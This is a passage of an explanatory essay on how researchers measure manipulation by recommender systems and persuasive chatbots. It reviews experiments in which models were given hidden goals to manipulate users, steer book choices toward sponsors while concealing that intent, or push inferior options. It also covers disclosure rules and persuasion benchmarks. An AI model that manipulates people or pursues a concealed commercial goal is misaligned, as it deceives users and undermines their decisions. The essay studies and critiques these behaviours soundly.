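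Surveys of individuals may also miss harms to society. White takes his definition of automated influence from the philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar, who hold that the main wrongs are structural. They worry more about the power a few companies gain over everyone than about what happens to each person. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a campaign changes one vote in 500. That would be about two votes in a survey of 1,000 people, too few for the researchers to notice, but 20,000 votes among 10 million voters, which could decide a close election.

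Susser and Grimaldi partly allow for this objection, since their question about public debate compares places rather than people. They do not ask who holds the power, although Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues list one group's power over another as one reason influence may be wrong. Researchers could measure how much of a country's news passes through one company's ranking system, and whether outsiders can inspect that system. They could not determine how much power is too much by measuring it, because that is a political question.

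### What self-reports can show

If manipulation is covert, people whom a company has successfully manipulated will tend to say they weren't manipulated, and so will people whom nobody has tried to manipulate. Researchers therefore can't distinguish the two groups by asking them directly.

Self-reports are still good evidence of what people believe, and a researcher who knows how a system works can check those beliefs against the facts. She could also test whether the system's influence depends on users not knowing how it works. Suppose she explains the walking app's prompts to a random half of its users and sends the others a message of the same length about how the app counts steps. If both groups walk as much as before and keep the prompts on, the influence probably didn't depend much on ignorance. If more people in the informed group switch the prompts off, the influence may have depended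 on ignorance, but they might also have switched them off because any mention of nudging makes people suspicious.

Susser and Grimaldi conclude that values should drive the choice of empirical questions, "rather than the reverse". Deciding to count the users who know about a nudge, for example, does not determine whether the answer is 30% or 60%, so it is partly a mistake to worry that researchers who look for manipulation will be sure to find it.

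Researchers can still introduce bias through what they leave out. Susser and Grimaldi want to know whether the good outweighs the bad, but most of their questions are about the bad. In *The Ethics of Nudging* (2015), Sunstein argues that some nudges promote autonomy because they free up people's time and attention for what matters most to them. Researchers whose surveys ask only whether people feel exploited cannot detect this benefit. They could ask about both, and say in advance which results would count against their concerns.

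They could also report their findings separately instead of combining them into a single verdict on manipulation. For the walking app, they would state how many users knew about the prompts, how many could easily have found out, whether the prompts exploited a weakness, and whether users wanted to walk more. A reader who accepts Sunstein's conditions and one who thinks manipulation must be covert could then use the same study, even if they disagreed about whether the app was manipulative.

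## Applying the argument to conversational AI

Susser and Grimaldi published their paper in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, and they do not discuss chatbots like it. A chatbot that someone uses to change people's minds still fits their definition of automated influence, because it adapts each reply to what a person has just written and can do so for millions of people at once. Researchers can measure only whether the chatbot changes people's minds, or they can also examine how it tries to persuade them.

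### Process harm and outcome harm

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) distinguished process harm, which comes from how an AI system influences someone, from outcome harm, which comes from what that person then believes or does. Susser co-wrote the paper with 19 others, most of them at Google DeepMind.

El-Sayed and colleagues count manipulation as a kind of persuasion, whereas the 2021 paper uses "persuasion" only for influence that leaves the decision to the person. On their account, rational persuasion does no process harm but can still lead to a harmful outcome. For example, a chatbot might give someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and she might then develop an eating disorder. Manipulation always does some process harm, because it exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that damage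 a person's ability to decide. One conversation can contain both rational persuasion and manipulation, as when a fitness coach cites the medical evidence and then shames the client about his body.

El-Sayed and colleagues focus on the process for several reasons. Outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories, for example, may help one user but endanger another who is already underweight. A developer can't foresee every such case but can check a model's responses for lies and appeals to guilt. They also expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, because people with impaired judgment tend to make worse choices.

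More surprisingly, they rank personalisation as the least risky of the six mechanisms they consider. A chatbot that recommends the train to one person by saying it is fast and to another by saying it is green has tailored its message, but has given both a real reason. Tailoring becomes dangerous when it makes manipulation more effective, for example by directing frightening messages at anxious people.

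### Attempts and results

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured the process and the outcome separately. They cite Susser's 2019 article on manipulation but not the 2021 paper, so there is no reason to credit the 2021 paper with their design.

The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for experiments on public policy, finance and health. In the finance version, American participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third of all participants then read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and an instruction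 not to deceive people or invent facts. Afterwards, participants stated their view again and could act on it, for example by staking part of a bonus on their investment plan.

To measure the process, the researchers had a second AI model, the judge model, search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the tested model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The lower figure is the better guide to the tested model's propensity to manipulate, since nobody had asked it to. The researchers had validated the judge model only on policy conversations, so they report no rates for finance or health.

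The outcomes differed much less. On policy, both versions of the chatbot changed opinions more than the cards did, but the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference. In finance, the instruction led more people to strengthen a view they already leaned towards, but not to change sides or stake more money. The instruction mattered more in health, where the chatbot told to manipulate got more people to change sides than the other chatbot or the cards did.

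People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned other groups. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because the person was already resisting.

The policy result is close to what Susser and Grimaldi had in mind. A developer who measured only changes of opinion would have judged the two chatbots about the same, although one used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies. The result also casts some doubt on the expectation that more process harm will bring more outcome harm, but the doubt is limited because a changed opinion is not necessarily harmful.

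### What a changed mind doesn't show

Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons. An investor may switch to the risky fund because the model made her afraid of missing out, or because it pointed out that she has five years to recover from a bad year, and the measure counts both. Comparing the chatbots with the cards does not separate these cases, since the cards were also one-sided and a conversation differs from a card in many other ways. A chatbot that argued openly and honestly for the same fund would have been a more useful comparison.

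The funds and health supplements were fictitious because researchers cannot ethically seriously harm people to find out whether an AI system could. They therefore treat small changes in belief and behaviour as a warning of what might happen when more is at stake.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets a much higher bar. It bans certain manipulative practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". Under the draft that El-Sayed and colleagues quote, the technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading her to take a decision she would not otherwise have taken, and significant harm must follow or be likely to. If a chatbot tries to make a thousand people feel guilty and they all ignore it, nobody has decided differently, so a ban in these terms would probably not apply. On the DeepMind account, the chatbot may still have done process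 harm to each of them.

The law may still be right, since a ban on every appeal to guilt would be absurd. But researchers who measured influence by the legal test would miss most of what Susser and Grimaldi ask them to look for in the 2021 paper. Akbulut and colleagues add that harms too small to matter to one person may be serious across a whole society, and that before a model's release, its behaviour is the main thing a developer can reliably observe.

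### A shopping assistant with sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States each choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored. The sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the rest, and someone choosing blindly would pick one about 20% of the time.

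Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models from early 2026. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1. The researchers then explained the sponsorship and let them decide again. The table matches the results to three of the questions in the 2021 paper.

| What participants used | How hard is it to resist? (chose a sponsored book) | Do people know? (detection score) | Do they regret it once they know? (change in share keeping the book) |
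|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

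Moving from a search page to a chat window made little difference by itself to how often people chose sponsored books. The large increase came when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade. It then praised the sponsored books and talked down the others, adding caveats to them far more often and giving many of them only a flat sentence. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot talked down the others more, but extra praise had no clear association with their choices.

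To calculate the detection score, the researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of people reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the average score of 17.9%. Most people scored zero because they noticed no bias, but those who did notice it were usually right about the books.

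The score is harder to interpret for the labelled chatbot. Someone who saw every "Sponsored" label but thought the advice was fair would report no bias and score zero. A score of 35.1% therefore doesn't mean that almost two-thirds of people failed to see which books were sponsored.

The chatbot that hid its intent sold fewer sponsored books than the one that persuaded freely. A ranking by effectiveness would make it the milder of the two, but someone who thinks covert influence is worse might reverse the order. However, it also used gentler tactics, with fewer caveats about the other books and much fuller descriptions of them, so even an ethicist who cares about covertness would have reasons on both sides.

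About 39% of people who talked to the freely persuading chatbot chose an unsponsored book. Many of them had presumably read the same slanted descriptions as everyone else. If those descriptions interfered with their reasoning, they suffered process harm even though the attempt to persuade them failed. Salvi and colleagues classified the tactics in every persuasive conversation, so they could count how often this happened.

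The evidence on regret is weaker. Between 30% and 39% of each group initially kept their book, so a net fall of 5 points is equivalent to about one in seven of those people changing their minds. Salvi and colleagues argue that the chatbot had created genuine conviction, because people it had persuaded were as likely as others to keep their books. That interpretation is rather generous, since most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had just chosen. Those who gave up their books after the debriefing may also have done so because they were annoyed at being steered, even if they were happy with the book.

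The experiment also doesn't show that anyone lost money, since participants spent none of their own and the sponsored books were no worse than the others. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes a more direct test of economic harm, in which Sabour and colleagues gave AI advisers a hidden objective. The odds that people would choose the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings would have missed the problem.

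### Does awareness protect autonomy?

Labels and an advance warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points and tested the labelled chatbot a few weeks after the unlabelled one, so they may have missed a modest effect. Still, more than half of the people who received a warning chose a sponsored book.

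This counts against the hope that a label will let people resist, but less clearly against Susser's view that manipulation has to be covert. A reader who knows that a novel is sponsored and wants it anyway may have made up her own mind. A label could protect her autonomy without changing what she buys, so it would be a mistake to judge disclosure only by whether sales fell.

The label identified the sponsored books but didn't disclose that the chatbot was disparaging the others, which it did about as much as when there were no labels, so participants knew something about the chatbot's purpose but little about its methods. After the debriefing, the share of participants who kept their books fell as much among those who had seen labels as among those who hadn't, which suggests that both groups had learned something new.

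Fuller disclosure can substantially reduce a chatbot's influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without any disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

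The label probably failed because people already knew what it disclosed. At least 98% of people in every group correctly said that they had talked to an AI chatbot. Yet Article 50 of the AI Act has required roughly the same disclosure since 2 August 2026. Chatbot providers must make sure that users know they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr would add a duty to disclose what the chatbot is trying to do.

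The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why their disclosure worked when the bookshop's warning had no clear effect. The disclosure revealed the chatbot's methods as well as its purpose, which may have helped, and people may also be more guarded about politics than about novels.

People who read the instructions also rated the conversation as more manipulative. On Susser's account, disclosing the instructions should have made the conversation less manipulative, because less of the influence was hidden. The ratings seem to reflect how much people knew about the attempted influence.

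### One score for persuasiveness

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, so developers also use automated tests in which another AI model plays the person or judges the result. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine such tests on the same fifteen models. In one, the model tries to talk a simulated person into eating less meat, and in another it plays a con artist asking for money.

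They compared the resulting rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. A ρ of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Suppose one test ranks four models A, B, C, D and another ranks them C, B, A, D. A and C each differ by two places, so Σd² is 8 and ρ is 1 − 48/60, or 0.2.

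The real tests agreed about as poorly. The average correlation between the eight tests that gave reliable results was 0.25, and it was zero when only the five most advanced models were included. Seven models came first in at least one of the nine tests. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, came first in two and last in another.

This is partly because a score depends on both how well a model persuades and how often it tries to. One test asks the model to write a paragraph supporting a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it argued for the falsehood, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A low score on this test can therefore belong to a very capable persuader that usually declines, which is reassuring only as long as nobody finds a way around its refusals.

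When Dementaviciute and colleagues left out refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose only to 0.34, so refusals don't fully explain why it was low. The tests of rational persuasion correlated moderately well with one another, partly because more capable models tend to do better on them. The three reliable tests of manipulation hardly correlated at all. This pattern is tentative because there were so few tests, and a simulated reader may not respond as a person would.

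Even if the tests agreed perfectly, a single score could not measure ethical risk. Two models might each persuade 60% of people and get the same score, though one explained the evidence and the other frightened them. The score also doesn't measure whether the claims were true, which matters because Hackenburg and colleagues found that an instruction that made a model more persuasive could also make it less accurate. All nine tests include an instruction to persuade, so none of them measures the model's propensity to manipulate people when nobody has asked it to. To assess ethical risk, a developer would have to report ability, refusals and propensity separately, and then consider what the operator wants the model to do.

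### Questions nobody has answered yet

Susser and Grimaldi also wanted to know how much personal information is needed to target people, and whether people censor themselves because they are targeted. The chatbot experiments don't measure either. Self-censorship may matter more with chatbots than it did with advertisements, because people may confide in a chatbot about a debt or a divorce. If they learn that it has sponsors, they may stop asking for help they need.

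Little is known about long-term effects either. The book buyers had a single session with the chatbot, and repeated use might make people more trusting or more suspicious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that some changes of opinion last for weeks, but that doesn't show whether regular users get worse at questioning what a chatbot tells them. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people recovered most slowly from manipulation that relied on authority, and that the effects might spread from one user to another. The study had only 120 participants, so its findings are preliminary.

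Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, object that most research on AI persuasion measures only short-term changes in attitude. They examined conversations in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and found that some people dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible. They worry that such attempts may strengthen the beliefs of those who resist. An average can hide this effect. If 80 people move 10 points towards the truth and 20 move 10 points away, the average change is a gain of 6 points.

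The largest gap concerns society as a whole, because an experiment on individual conversations can't show what happens when millions of people take advice from the same few models. To find out, researchers would have to compare whole places, as Susser and Grimaldi proposed for social media. A company that introduced sponsored answers in one country before another would create a useful comparison if it let outside researchers see the data.
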